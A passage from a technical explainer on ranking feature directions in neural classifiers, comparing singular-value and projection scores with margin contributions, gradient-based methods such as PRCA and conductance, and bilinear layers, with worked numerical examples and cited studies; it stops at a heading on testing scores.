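margin = s_1 (v_1 · x)(u_1 · d) + s_2 (v_2 · x)(u_2 · d) + … + β

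where β is the difference between the two constants. Direction i therefore contributes

s_i (v_i · x)(u_i · d)

to the margin. The first two factors make up the signal. The last factor, u_i · d, is the alignment of the output direction with the difference between the readouts. Projection scores use either the projection or the signal, and neither includes the alignment. If we swapped the readouts for cat and dog, every decision between the two would reverse, but every projection and every signal would stay the same.

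If each output serves as one logit, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the input (3, 1) into logits of 7 for "cat" and 5 for "dog". The signals along the two singular directions are 8.49 and 1.41. The readouts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their difference d is (1, −1), and its alignments with the two directions are 0 and 1.41. Multiplying each signal by its alignment gives contributions of 0 and 2, so the whole margin comes from the direction with the smaller signal.

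Contributions don't depend on the arbitrary signs of singular vectors. Reversing v_i and u_i together flips the signs of both the projection and the alignment, so the two changes cancel. Tied singular values are still a problem, as they were for the canary.

A feature's signal does limit how much it can contribute to the decision. Since u_i has length one, the alignment can't exceed the length of d, so the contribution can't exceed the signal times |d|. Removing a direction therefore can't reverse the decision if its signal is smaller than the margin divided by |d|. Removing one with a signal above that threshold could reverse the decision, but won't necessarily. In the cat-and-dog example, the threshold is 2/1.41, or 1.41.

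The formula is exact when the readout is linear. If more ReLU layers follow, their output can depend on several directions jointly, so the margin no longer splits into one term per direction.

### Directions that can't change the decision

The null space of a matrix is the set of inputs that it maps to zero. If part of an activation lies in a layer's null space, removing that part doesn't change the layer's output, however large its projection is.

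This matters most for scores that take their directions from activations. In the earlier example, lighting ranked first by variance even after centring, but it has no effect on the decision if the final layer gives it a weight of 0. In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) point out that their own first step factors a layer's activations without considering whether later layers use the resulting directions. They also note that a derivative close to zero can cancel a high activation. They therefore rank the vectors by their effect on the output instead of by singular value.

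A component in a layer's null space has no effect through that layer, but it can still affect a later layer in ResNets and transformers, because their skip connections add a layer's input to its output.

A direction can also carry a large signal through the layer but raise every logit by the same amount. Its alignment is then zero for every pair of classes. It changes neither the decision nor the probabilities, which depend only on differences between logits. The first direction in the cat-and-dog example does this.

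Most directions in a typical final layer have no effect on the decision. With ten classes, nine differences between readouts determine all the margins, because the other differences are combinations of those nine. If the layer receives 512 activations, the decision depends on at most nine dimensions, and changes along the other 503 or more don't affect any margin.

Some directions matter for one pair of classes and not for another. Suppose one direction responds to fur and another to the shape of the ears, and the readouts are (2, 1) for "cat", (2, −1) for "dog" and (−2, 0) for "truck". A photograph with a fur signal of 3 and an ear signal of 0.5 gives these contributions:

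| | Cat over dog | Cat over truck |
|---|---|---|
| Fur, signal 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Ear shape, signal 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Fur is decisive when the alternative is "truck" but irrelevant when it is "dog", so a single score of 3 can't be an accurate measure of its importance in both cases. Brown observed that the top singular vector in several layers of VGG-16 responded to something like fur. That feature could therefore play a large role in some decisions and none in others.

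### A large signal that hardly matters

A direction with a nonzero alignment can still have a misleading rank. Suppose W has rows (10, 0) and (0, 1), so its singular vectors are the coordinate axes. The input is x = (1, 1), the readout difference is d = (0.01, 1) and the constant is −0.5.

| | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 1 | 1 |
| Signal | 10 | 1 |
| Alignment | 0.01 | 1 |
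| Contribution to the margin | 0.1 | 1 |
| Margin after removing the direction | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The margin is 0.1 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.6. Removing the direction with a signal of 10 lowers the margin to 0.5 and doesn't change the decision. Removing the direction with a signal of 1 lowers it to −0.4 and reverses the decision. The first direction has ten times the signal of the second but contributes a tenth as much to the margin. Adding ReLU after the layer doesn't change these numbers, because the outputs are never negative in this example.

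Checking which classes produce a strong signal doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the first direction has a signal of 10 in every photograph of a cat and 0 in every photograph of a dog. An observer could identify the cats perfectly from this signal, and with a suitable threshold the hypergraph method would mark the direction as significant for cats and not for dogs. But the direction would still add only 0.1 to the margin, so this classifier barely uses the information in the signal.

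### Changing the ranking without changing the classifier

The size of a signal depends partly on the scale of the numbers inside the network, which has no effect on the output. For any positive number c,

ReLU(c a) = c ReLU(a)

so we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, and the network still gives the same output for every input.

For example, a layer could have rows (1, 0) and (0, 2) and no bias, followed by ReLU and a single output that adds the two neurons. Rescaling the first neuron by a factor of 10 changes its row to (10, 0) and its outgoing weight to 0.1.

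| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value for the first axis | 1 | 10 |
| Singular value for the second axis | 2 | 2 |
| Top singular vector | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Signals for the input (1, 1) | 1 and 2 | 10 and 2 |
| Output for the input (1, 1) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.1 × 10 + 2 = 3 |

The two networks compute the same function, so their decisions depend on their inputs in the same way. But the axis with the largest signal is the second in one network and the first in the other. A ranking by signal therefore depends on more than the function a network computes.

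Rescaling also changes scores computed from activations. In the picture used to illustrate Eigen-CAM, the map showed the dog. If we multiply the cat channel by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the logits remain 2 for "dog" and 0.75 for "cat". But the singular values become 30 for the cat and 5.66 for the dog, so the map shows the cat.

Including the alignment doesn't fully remove this dependence, because rescaling can rotate the singular vectors. In the cat-and-dog example with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), multiplying the first row by 10 and dividing the matching readout weight by 10 keeps the logits at 7 and 5. But the first singular vector turns from 45 degrees to about 27 degrees from the horizontal axis, and the contributions change from 0 and 2 to 1.38 and 0.62. Both pairs add up to 2, the margin, and each is correct for its own singular vectors. Removing the same fixed direction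 from the input of both networks, by contrast, has an identical effect on their outputs.

In practice, training determines the scale, and this may make projection scores more informative. Many networks are trained with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Among all rescalings of a neuron, the penalty is lowest when the incoming and outgoing weight vectors have the same length, so a neuron with large incoming weights tends to have large outgoing weights too. This gives large singular values some connection to how much later layers use a feature. But large outgoing weights can still raise two logits equally, which adds nothing to the margin between them.

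### Low-variance components that predict the outcome

Statisticians debated a similar problem decades ago in principal component regression, which predicts an outcome from the principal components of a set of predictors instead of the predictors themselves. Researchers originally judged each component by its association with the outcome. Several later publications recommended keeping the components with large variance and dropping the rest. Mosteller and Tukey, for example, argued that nature is "tricky, but not downright mean", so low-variance components were unlikely to matter.

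Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, called this a misconception and gave four counterexamples:

| Subject | Number of predictors | Low-variance component that mattered | Share of the predictors' variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical engineering | 9 | Eighth | 0.06% |
| Date of monsoon onset | 10 | Tenth | Under 1% |
| Economics | 6 | Fourth and fifth | 0.25% and 0.04% |
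| Height of the cloud base | 3 | Third | 0.4% |

In the cloud example, two of the predictors are the surface temperature and the dew point, the temperature at which the surface air would be saturated with water vapour. The two usually rise and fall together, so their difference varies much less than their sum. But the difference measures humidity, which is related to cloud height. Jolliffe tested this on data from Cardiff Airport for 1966 to 1973, with sea-surface temperature as the third predictor. The last component was approximately the difference between temperature and dew point, and it was easily the most important predictor despite having only 0.4% of the variance.

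Each day's weather has a small projection onto this component, and the regression gives that projection a large weight. A method that keeps only the components with the largest variance would discard the best predictor before the regression begins.

The examples show that variance can be a bad guide, but not how often, because Jolliffe chose them to make the point. He suspected that such cases were fairly common, but acknowledged that in the two best-known examples of the time, only the high-variance components had seemed to matter (the first three of five in one, and the first six of thirteen in the other). Neural networks also differ from regressions on fixed data, such as the weather data, because training changes a network's activations and could in principle enlarge the differences that matter for the task.

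### Features that dominate a network's activations

Training doesn't always do this. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small four-layer network to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even. Each feature had its own output, computed linearly from the last hidden layer, and the two features were statistically independent. The trained network reported both perfectly on new examples.

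Lampinen and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer's activations they could predict from each feature's value alone. The easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one around 5%, according to a later paper on the same work, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, defined entirely by the easy feature.

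As we would expect from these shares, when Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but no better than chance on the hard one. The hard feature required at least four components. When they dropped the top components instead, accuracy fell less on the hard feature than on the easy one.

They checked that the network used both representations. For each feature, they took the difference between the activations predicted when the feature was present and when it was absent, then added or subtracted multiples of this difference. Moving far enough along the easy feature's direction reversed the network's answer about the easy feature for every test example, without changing any answer about the hard one. Moving along the hard feature's direction likewise reversed every answer about the hard feature. Extremely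 large changes in that direction also affected the easy feature, but smaller changes were enough to reverse the hard feature's answers. The small difference in activations affected its own output as decisively as the large difference affected the other output, because the readout was more sensitive to the small one.

Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and the variance it explained kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network learned the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but the easy feature still dominated. The rest of the imbalance arises because a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, using different intermediate results, which spreads the relevant variance over more directions. The gap disappeared when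 they both trained on the hard feature first and counted all the patterns in the four relevant entries.

How often a feature occurs in the training data also affects how much variance it explains. Features present in only 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, even though the network's outputs were perfectly accurate for all of them. The variance along a direction therefore depends partly on how the network was trained.

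We can't correct a projection score by discounting easy features, because the bias varies between networks. Lampinen and colleagues trained image classifiers to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. Convolutional networks without skip connections represented colour most strongly, as expected, because it was the easiest feature to learn. Colour was also the easiest for ResNets, but they represented shape most strongly. When the images had three objects and the networks also had to compare two of them, the differences had mostly disappeared by the last hidden layer. In the small networks, one combination of training settings produced a slight bias towards the hard feature.

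These experiments give each feature its own output. In an ordinary classifier, several features may provide evidence for the same label, and the classifier may then rely more on those that are strongly represented. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training new classifiers on the activations of the trained networks, using a label that both features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the new classifiers relied much more on the easy feature. They also cite a study of ResNets trained on ImageNet, in which simpler features tended to be more important to the network's decisions, though complex ones still contributed. Strong representation can therefore make later layers more likely to rely on a feature, so a high projection score is some evidence that the decision depends on it.

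### Removing singular values from transformers

The experiments above concern the variance of activations, while Staats and colleagues tested the singular values of weights. They ranked the singular values of each weight matrix in Pythia-410M, a small language model, from largest to smallest and split them into ten equal groups. Then they set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type, such as those that produce the attention queries, and measured the increase in perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a larger increase means more damage.

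Removing the largest tenth of the singular values did great damage in every type of matrix. In the attention heads' query, key and value matrices, the damage shrank steadily as the removed values got smaller. These results support ranking by singular value. But in the two matrices of the fully connected layers, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle of the range.

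Staats and colleagues connect this to the shape of the matrices. At the start of training, a square matrix of random weights has many singular values close to zero, so a small one may belong to a direction that training didn't change. In a matrix that isn't square, such as those in the fully connected layers, all the singular values start well above zero. Training can lower one of them to weaken its direction relative to the others, which makes the small value part of what the network has learned.

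The finding that small singular values matter mainly after fine-tuning comes from a second experiment. It used BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, so the fine-tuned model was a classifier:

| Singular values removed | Removed first, then fine-tuned | Fine-tuned first, then removed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest tenth | Large drop in accuracy | Close to random guessing |
| Smallest tenth | Within the variation between training runs | Sharp drop in accuracy |

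Fine-tuning can evidently compensate for small singular values that are missing from the start, but it relies on them if they are available. Staats and colleagues report in the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper that after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth of the singular values can be the third most influential tenth.

Each of these tests removes many directions from many matrices at once and measures average performance. The tests show that small singular values can matter collectively, but they don't identify a single direction that determined a particular answer.

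### When the large directions carry the decision

Large singular values often do carry most of what a classifier needs, and low-rank compression depends on this. Compression keeps the k largest singular values of a matrix and sets the rest to zero. This changes the layer's output by at most s_(k+1) |x|, where s_(k+1) is the largest value removed, so with a linear readout it changes the margin by at most

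s_(k+1) |x| |d|

If the removed values are small enough, the decision can't change, whatever the alignments are.

Networks can often tolerate more compression than this limit guarantees. The CIFAR-10 network that Dittmer and colleagues compressed kept most of its accuracy with 32 of its 300 singular values, but they retrained it frequently. Staats and colleagues tested a similar network, with three hidden layers of 512 neurons and an accuracy of 53%. Removing the smallest 20% of its singular values without retraining had a negligible effect.

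They also found that this robustness depended on how much training had changed the weights. A second network with the same layers, trained in a way that barely changed its weights from their random starting values, reached 44% accuracy. Removing the same share of singular values reduced its accuracy significantly. In another pair of networks, they trained all the layers of one and left the first two layers of the other at their random starting values. They then removed singular values that made up 80% of the total in the first two layers of each network. The fully trained network fell from 53.5% to about 50% accuracy, while the other fell from 46% to random guessing. Large singular values seem to be a better guide in layers where training has changed the weights substantially.

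Successful compression shows that the directions it keeps are jointly sufficient for most decisions, but not that each one is necessary. If we added a direction with a huge singular value and no alignment with any difference between readouts, compression would keep it first, even though removing it wouldn't change accuracy. Overall accuracy can also be high when the compressed classifier fails on individual inputs. For example, keeping only the larger singular value of the cat-and-dog matrix gives logits of 6 and 6 for the input (3, 1), so the classifier can no longer choose between the two classes.

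Ranking directions in the last hidden layer by variance works best under neural collapse, which researchers have observed in classifiers that keep training after they classify every training image correctly. The layer's activations for all training images of a class move towards the class average. If the classes are equally common, these averages spread out evenly around their common centre, and the readout for each class points towards that class's average. Almost all the variance then comes from differences between classes rather than irrelevant variation such as lighting, so after centring, a direction with a large variance must distinguish some classes from others.

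Even complete collapse wouldn't make the individual scores meaningful, because it produces tied singular values, so the singular vectors aren't unique. With three classes, the centred averages are 120 degrees apart, like the three features in the earlier example. If the averages and the readouts both equal those three vectors, the margin of the first class over the second is 1.5 for an image of the first class. The two directions contribute 1.5 and 0 to this margin if the singular vectors are the ordinary axes, but 0.32 and 1.18 if they are the diagonals.

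Collapse also removes the information needed to tell which feature mattered. If every training photograph of a cat produces the same activation, a striped cat and a plain one have the same projections onto every direction. The scores at that layer can show that the network has recognised a cat, but any role the stripes played is visible only in earlier layers, where lighting and background still contribute to the variance.

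## How can the score take the class output into account?

If the logits depend linearly on a layer, we can turn a signal into a contribution by multiplying it by the direction's alignment with the readout difference. A deeper network has no fixed readout, but we can use the gradient instead. The gradient of an output is the list of its derivatives with respect to each activation, and it describes how the output responds to small changes in the activations at the current input. Some methods use the gradient to re-rank the singular vectors, and others use it to choose different directions. We can also build a classifier whose logits split exactly into one term per direction.

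### Ranking the same vectors again

Graziani and colleagues keep the singular vectors of a layer's activations but don't rank them by singular value. They store each image's activation as a column, so their directions are left singular vectors. (With one row per image, they would be right singular vectors.) Each direction v gets the score

(v · a)(v · g)

averaged over the images, where a is the activation and g is the gradient of the output. If the readout is linear, g is the readout itself and the score is exactly the direction's contribution. In the cat-and-dog example, the activation is (7, 5) and the gradient of the margin is (1, −1), so the two diagonals score 0 and 2, as before.

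For convolutional layers, Graziani and colleagues give a different formula. They multiply the activations and gradients channel by channel, average over the positions in the image, and then project the result onto the singular vectors. In the example, the channel-by-channel product is (7, −5), and its projections onto the diagonals are 1.41 and 8.49. The first diagonal has a positive score even though it contributes nothing to the margin. Reversing a singular vector also changes the sign of its score, whereas the score from the first formula stays the same because the two minus signs cancel.

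The last step of the ranking compares classes:

z = (average score for the class − average score for other classes) / (standard deviation for other classes)

If the averages are 0.5 and 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, z is 2. A direction that scores the same for every class has a z of zero, so features that all classes share are removed. But z measures how distinctive a score is, not how large. A direction with averages of 0.02 and 0 and a standard deviation of 0.005 has a z of 4, so it ranks above the first direction although its effect on the output is much smaller.

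Some singular vectors still mix features. In Inception V3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, the top vector for "police van" responded to tyres and police markings but also to dogs' chests. Graziani and colleagues separate such features by clustering the activations of the images with the largest projections onto a vector, then using each cluster's average activation as a new direction. This split the police-van vector into one direction for police markings and one for dog fur. Another vector split into directions for babies, teddy bears and necklaces. The new directions are no longer perpendicular, so their scores don't add up to a total. Most singular vectors in the layer didn't need splitting, but many individual neurons did.

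In a study, 30 participants saw five image fragments per question, four for one direction and one for another, and picked out the odd one with an average accuracy of 0.88 (guessing would give 0.2). This shows that people can recognise the directions, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses them.

To remove a direction, Graziani and colleagues set weights to zero where that direction had large entries. Removing the top five directions this way lowered accuracy on validation images from 0.762 to 0.676, while zeroing random weights lowered it to 0.734. The chosen weights matter more than random ones, but zeroing them also affects every other direction that passes through the same channels, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the five directions.

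### Choosing directions by relevance

Re-ranking can only choose among the singular vectors, and none of them may line up well with what later layers use. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, search all directions instead. Their method, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), finds the unit vector u that maximises the average of

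(u · a)(u · c)

over images of a class. The vector c, called the context vector, describes how the output responds to each activation. It can be the gradient, or it can come from another method of dividing the output among the activations, such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the output one layer at a time. The solution is the eigenvector of the average of a c^T + c a^T with the largest eigenvalue.

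If we ignore the output by replacing c with a, the method reduces to ordinary PCA without centring. The relevance scores over a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the total that the underlying method assigned to the layer.

The direction with the highest relevance isn't necessarily the one the classifier uses. If the readout is linear, c is the same for every image, and the u with the highest relevance points exactly halfway between the average activation and c. Suppose every image of a class has the activation (4, 3), where the first number measures lighting and the second measures stripes, and the logit equals the second number. Then c = (0, 1), and the logit is 3.

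| Direction | u · a | u · c | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA without centring, (0.8, 0.6) | 5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Stripes, (0, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| PRCA, (0.45, 0.89) | 4.47 | 0.89 | 4 |
| Perpendicular to PRCA, (0.89, −0.45) | 2.24 | −0.45 | −1 |

The PRCA direction is 27 degrees from the stripes direction, compared with 53 degrees for PCA. But the PRCA direction still includes some lighting, which has no effect on the logit, and its relevance of 4 is greater than the logit. The perpendicular direction has a relevance of −1, which brings the total down to the logit, even though no feature in this example counts against the class.

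Chormai and colleagues tested whether a single direction preserves the evidence for a class. They made heat maps from the relevance of one direction and scored them with a deletion test that removes patches of the image (lower is better). These are the results with LRP:

| Direction kept | VGG-16 | NFNet-F0 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.28 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| Most relevant single channel | 7.67 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
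| PCA without centring | 7.92 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| PRCA | 5.36 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| All activations | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |

The first two networks classified ImageNet photographs, and ResNet-18 classified scenes. On NFNet-F0, the direction with the largest activations did worse than a random direction, while PRCA did almost as well as the full activations. On ResNet-18, the differences among PRCA, PCA and the best channel were smaller than the error bars.

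On VGG-16, one PRCA direction did better than all the activations together. Chormai and colleagues suggest that the remaining activations contain evidence against the class, and that this evidence hides weaker evidence for the class. The lighting example shows that negative relevance can also arise from the choice of directions.

A related method from the same paper, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), splits the activations into several perpendicular subspaces that each have high relevance for some images. For the class "basketball", four subspaces picked out the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. For "carton", one subspace picked out watermarks in Chinese characters, which VGG-16 was already known to use as a cue.

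Chormai and colleagues added such watermarks to a quarter of the images from four similar classes, such as "crate" and "envelope", and accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. They then reduced the carton logit by the amount by which the watermark subspace's relevance exceeded its usual level. This raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so the relevance score captured a good part of the watermark's effect on the decisions.

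### Choosing directions by sensitivity

Another approach ignores the size of the activations and asks only which directions change the output most. For an output f and N inputs, the average gradient outer product is

G = (g_1 g_1^T + … + g_N g_N^T) / N

where g_n is the gradient of f at input n. The top eigenvector of G is the unit vector v that maximises the average of (v · g_n)². If we stack the gradients as the rows of a matrix, the eigenvectors of G are its right singular vectors, so this is again an SVD, but of derivatives instead of weights or activations.

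If f never changes along some directions, its gradients all lie in the subspace perpendicular to them, called the active subspace. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, also state the converse, that if every gradient lies in a subspace, moving perpendicular to it never changes the output. This requires the gradients at all possible inputs, but if they come only from a sample of images, a direction can have a zero eigenvalue and still affect the output for an image outside the sample.

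The score depends on which output is used as f. In the cat-and-dog example, the two logits taken together are most sensitive along (1, 1), but moving in that direction doesn't change the margin. If f is the margin, its gradient is (1, −1), and the only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue points along that gradient.

Squaring the gradients also removes their signs, so the eigenvalues can't show whether a direction raises or lowers the class output. They don't depend on how much of that direction a particular input contains, either. To score one image, we still need a product such as (v · a)(v · g).

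Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, used G to find which parts of a photograph a network relied on to classify whether a person was wearing lipstick. The diagonal of G, which gives the average squared sensitivity to each pixel, was largest around the eyes, a cue few people would have guessed. Editing the photographs confirmed that the network depended on this cue. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered its accuracy of 90.79% by only 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eye region lowered it by 27.22 points, to slightly above chance.

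### Could the weights already contain this information?

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also proposed the neural feature ansatz, which states that training makes W^T W proportional to G, where the gradients in G are taken with respect to the layer's input. The eigenvectors of W^T W are the right singular vectors of W, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values. If the ansatz held exactly, ranking directions by singular value would be the same as ranking them by the average sensitivity of the output. This would give the weight-based scores some of the justification they lack.

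In networks trained on 121 tabular datasets, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. Radhakrishnan and colleagues subtracted the starting weights before computing W^T W, so this result concerns what training added to the weights, whereas the projection scores use the final weights. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) notes that the match is typically high but not perfect, and depends on the starting weights, architecture, data and training procedure.

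Tansley and colleagues prove a version of the ansatz for linear networks with L layers:

W_1^T W_1 = G^(1/L)

where W_1 is the first layer's weight matrix. It holds exactly if the layers start out balanced, and the two sides converge during training if there is weight decay. Taking a power of G changes the spacing of the eigenvalues but not their order, so the ranking by singular value is correct in these networks.

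With ReLU, the ansatz can fail even if the network computes the right function. Tansley and colleagues give the example f(x) = ReLU(x_1) + ReLU(x_2), with inputs spread equally over the four quadrants. The weight matrix is the identity, so its singular values are tied and the weights favour no direction. But

G = ¼ × the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2)

has eigenvalues of 3/4 along (1, 1) and 1/4 along (1, −1). The output is more sensitive to changes that raise both inputs together, and no power of G is proportional to the identity.

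Rescaling neurons leads to the same conclusion, because it can reorder the singular vectors without changing the gradients with respect to the input. In the earlier rescaling example, W^T W can match a power of G for at most one of the two versions.

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) calls the ansatz an educated guess without a theoretical basis. It derives an alternative from the conditions that hold at convergence, and reports that this alternative matches the learned features more closely. For a trained classifier, computing G directly is safer than inferring it from the weights.

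### What a local gradient misses

A gradient describes how the output responds to small changes, but removing a feature from an activation is often a large change. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) illustrate this in *How Important Is a Neuron?* with saturation, where an output stops responding because it has reached its limit. Suppose a neuron computes y = 2x, and the output is the smaller of y and 1. (The paper prints "max", but its numbers fit the minimum.) At x = 1, y is 2 and the output is 1. The gradient is zero, so multiplying it by the activation gives a score of zero, even though setting y to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

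The product can also be too large. If the output is ReLU(y − 1) and y is 1.1, the gradient is 1 and the score is 1.1, although the output is only 0.1.

Saturation matters particularly for scores based on class probabilities, which Graziani and colleagues use in their formulas. With a softmax output, the derivative of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so the images that the network classifies most confidently have very little influence on the average. Using logits or margins avoids this problem, but earlier layers can still saturate.

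Dhamdhere and colleagues propose conductance, which adds up a neuron's effect along a straight path from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real input. In the two examples, it gives the correct values of 1 and 0.1. The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline, so the scores depend on the choice of baseline.

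The same calculation works for singular vectors, because we can insert a rotation to the new axes and back without changing the network's output. Chormai and colleagues call this construction a virtual layer and use it to extend other methods from neurons to directions.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also compared several scores with the effect of removing filters from an Inception network, one at a time, on 100 images. For each score, they tested the ten filters that it ranked highest:

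| Score | Correlation with the effect of removal |
|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 |

They warn that removing one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient, which favours gradient × activation. The comparison therefore doesn't show that this score is better than conductance. But it does show that the size of an activation predicts its effect poorly, even among the most active filters.

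### Logits that split exactly

Functions such as ReLU make all these approximations necessary. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study layers without them. A bilinear layer multiplies the input by two weight matrices, W and V, and then multiplies the two results entry by entry:

(W x) ⊙ (V x)

Each output is a product of two weighted sums. If the logits are linear in these outputs, each logit can be written as x^T Q x, with a symmetric matrix Q for each class. The eigenvectors v_i and eigenvalues λ_i of Q then give

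logit = λ_1 (v_1 · x)² + λ_2 (v_2 · x)² + …

The terms add up exactly to the logit for every input, and finding them requires no data. A direction supports the class if its eigenvalue is positive and opposes it if the eigenvalue is negative. Reversing an eigenvector does not change its term, because the projection is squared.

For example, let Q have rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the logit is 2 x_1 x_2. The eigenvalues are 1 along (1, 1)/√2 and −1 along (1, −1)/√2. For x = (3, 1), the squared projections are 8 and 2, and the logit is

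8 − 2 = 6

The SVD of the same matrix gives two singular values of 1, because singular values are never negative. A score that multiplied them by the squared projections would give 8 and 2, counting the opposing 2 as support and giving a total of 10 instead of 6. In the SVD, the minus sign appears as a left singular vector that points the opposite way from its right singular vector. Because the singular values are equal, the SVD could also return other pairs of vectors, whereas the eigenvalues 1 and −1 differ and so determine the two directions.

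An exact split still doesn't give a score for each input feature. In this example, the two terms describe the sum and difference of x_1 and x_2. The logit depends on the product of x_1 and x_2, so it would be zero if either feature were missing.

The margin between two classes has the same form, with Q replaced by the difference between the two classes' matrices. The eigenvectors of this difference generally differ from those of either class's matrix, so comparing cat with dog requires decomposing the difference matrix separately.

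### Bilinear classifiers on handwritten digits

Pearce and colleagues trained a classifier with one bilinear layer on MNIST. For each digit, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were large. The top two positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 responded to its top horizontal stroke in different positions. The next two responded to the lower part of the digit. The negative eigenvectors responded to shapes that a 5 doesn't have, such as an upward curve at the top right. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. When they repeated the training, the top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs.

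The clearest case for keeping the signs is a badly drawn 5 that the network classified correctly. The positive terms were about equally strong for 5, 6 and 8. The network chose 5 because the negative terms lowered its logit much less than the logits for the other digits. A score that counted only the positive terms would not have explained this choice.

Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to construct patterns that made the network classify an image as a chosen digit when added to it. These patterns lowered accuracy more than random rearrangements of the same pixels, which confirms that the eigenvector directions affect the output.

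The eigenvectors were easy to recognise only in networks trained with noise added to the images. Without the noise, they were concentrated on stray pixels near the edge, which showed that the networks were overfitting. Pearce and colleagues also warn that an eigenvector may mix several features, because eigenvectors must be perpendicular.

Bilinear layers performed almost as well as two alternatives in the paper's tests on small language models. With the same amount of training data, their loss was 1.337, compared with 1.332 for a ReLU-based layer and 1.321 for SwiGLU, which is common in current language models. With the same training time, the three losses were almost equal.

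### Deeper bilinear networks

With several bilinear layers, a logit is no longer a sum of squares. Each layer doubles the highest power of the input, so three layers can produce products of eight inputs. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) introduces such networks, called χ-nets, along with an algorithm for simplifying them, and presents the results as preliminary.

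The algorithm first rewrites the network so that every layer except the last has orthonormal weights, which removes arbitrary differences in scale between neurons. It then works back from the output, calculating how strongly the whole network depends on each direction in each hidden layer, and drops the directions that matter least. In a three-layer network trained on photographs of house numbers, this removed about 70% of the dimensions without lowering accuracy.

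Applying the SVD to each layer separately did not reveal this structure. Measured this way, the hidden layers had 83 to 229 effective dimensions, compared with 2 to 13 when the calculation included the other layers. The weight-based scores for ordinary classifiers also factor each layer separately, so they may overestimate the number of directions that matter.

This ranking covers all ten digits together. To explain a single digit, Dooms and colleagues took the eigenvectors of its logit in the last layer and traced them back to the pixels. In the first two layers, about 90% of the weight (measured by the norm) involved a constant input, so these layers were close to linear. Tracing the eigenvectors through this linear part produced recognisable digits but left out the remaining interactions. The sum is therefore exact for the inputs of the last bilinear layer but only approximate for the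 pixels.

The paper's abstract describes the accuracy as equal to that of ordinary networks, but its own comparison shows a small cost at every depth:

| Layers | χ-net | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

### Guarantees and requirements

| Method | What it guarantees | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors re-ranked by gradient × activation | With a linear readout and the original formula, exact contributions | Gradients and a labelled set of images |
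| PRCA | The highest average relevance of any direction, as defined by the chosen attribution method | Activations and context vectors for images of the class |
| Gradient outer product | The highest average squared sensitivity of any direction over the sample | Gradients of one output or margin |
| Bilinear layer | Terms that add up to the logit for every input | A classifier built with such a layer |

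The gradient-based methods work on existing classifiers, but their results depend on the images used, and they share the errors of local gradients unless they use something like conductance. A bilinear layer avoids both problems but requires a different model, and an explanation of that model doesn't automatically apply to the ReLU network it replaces.

Converting an existing network may be an alternative to training a new one. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the nonlinear function from the SwiGLU layers of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, while continuing to train the model. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained for the same time without the change, and the gap was still shrinking.

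## How can a score be checked?

If a high projection score means that a direction mattered to a decision, changing the activation along that direction should change the margin more than a comparable change along another direction would. Anyone with access to the network's internals can test this by removing the activation's component along the direction, but the result depends on what replaces that component and which other change we compare it with.

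### A test procedure

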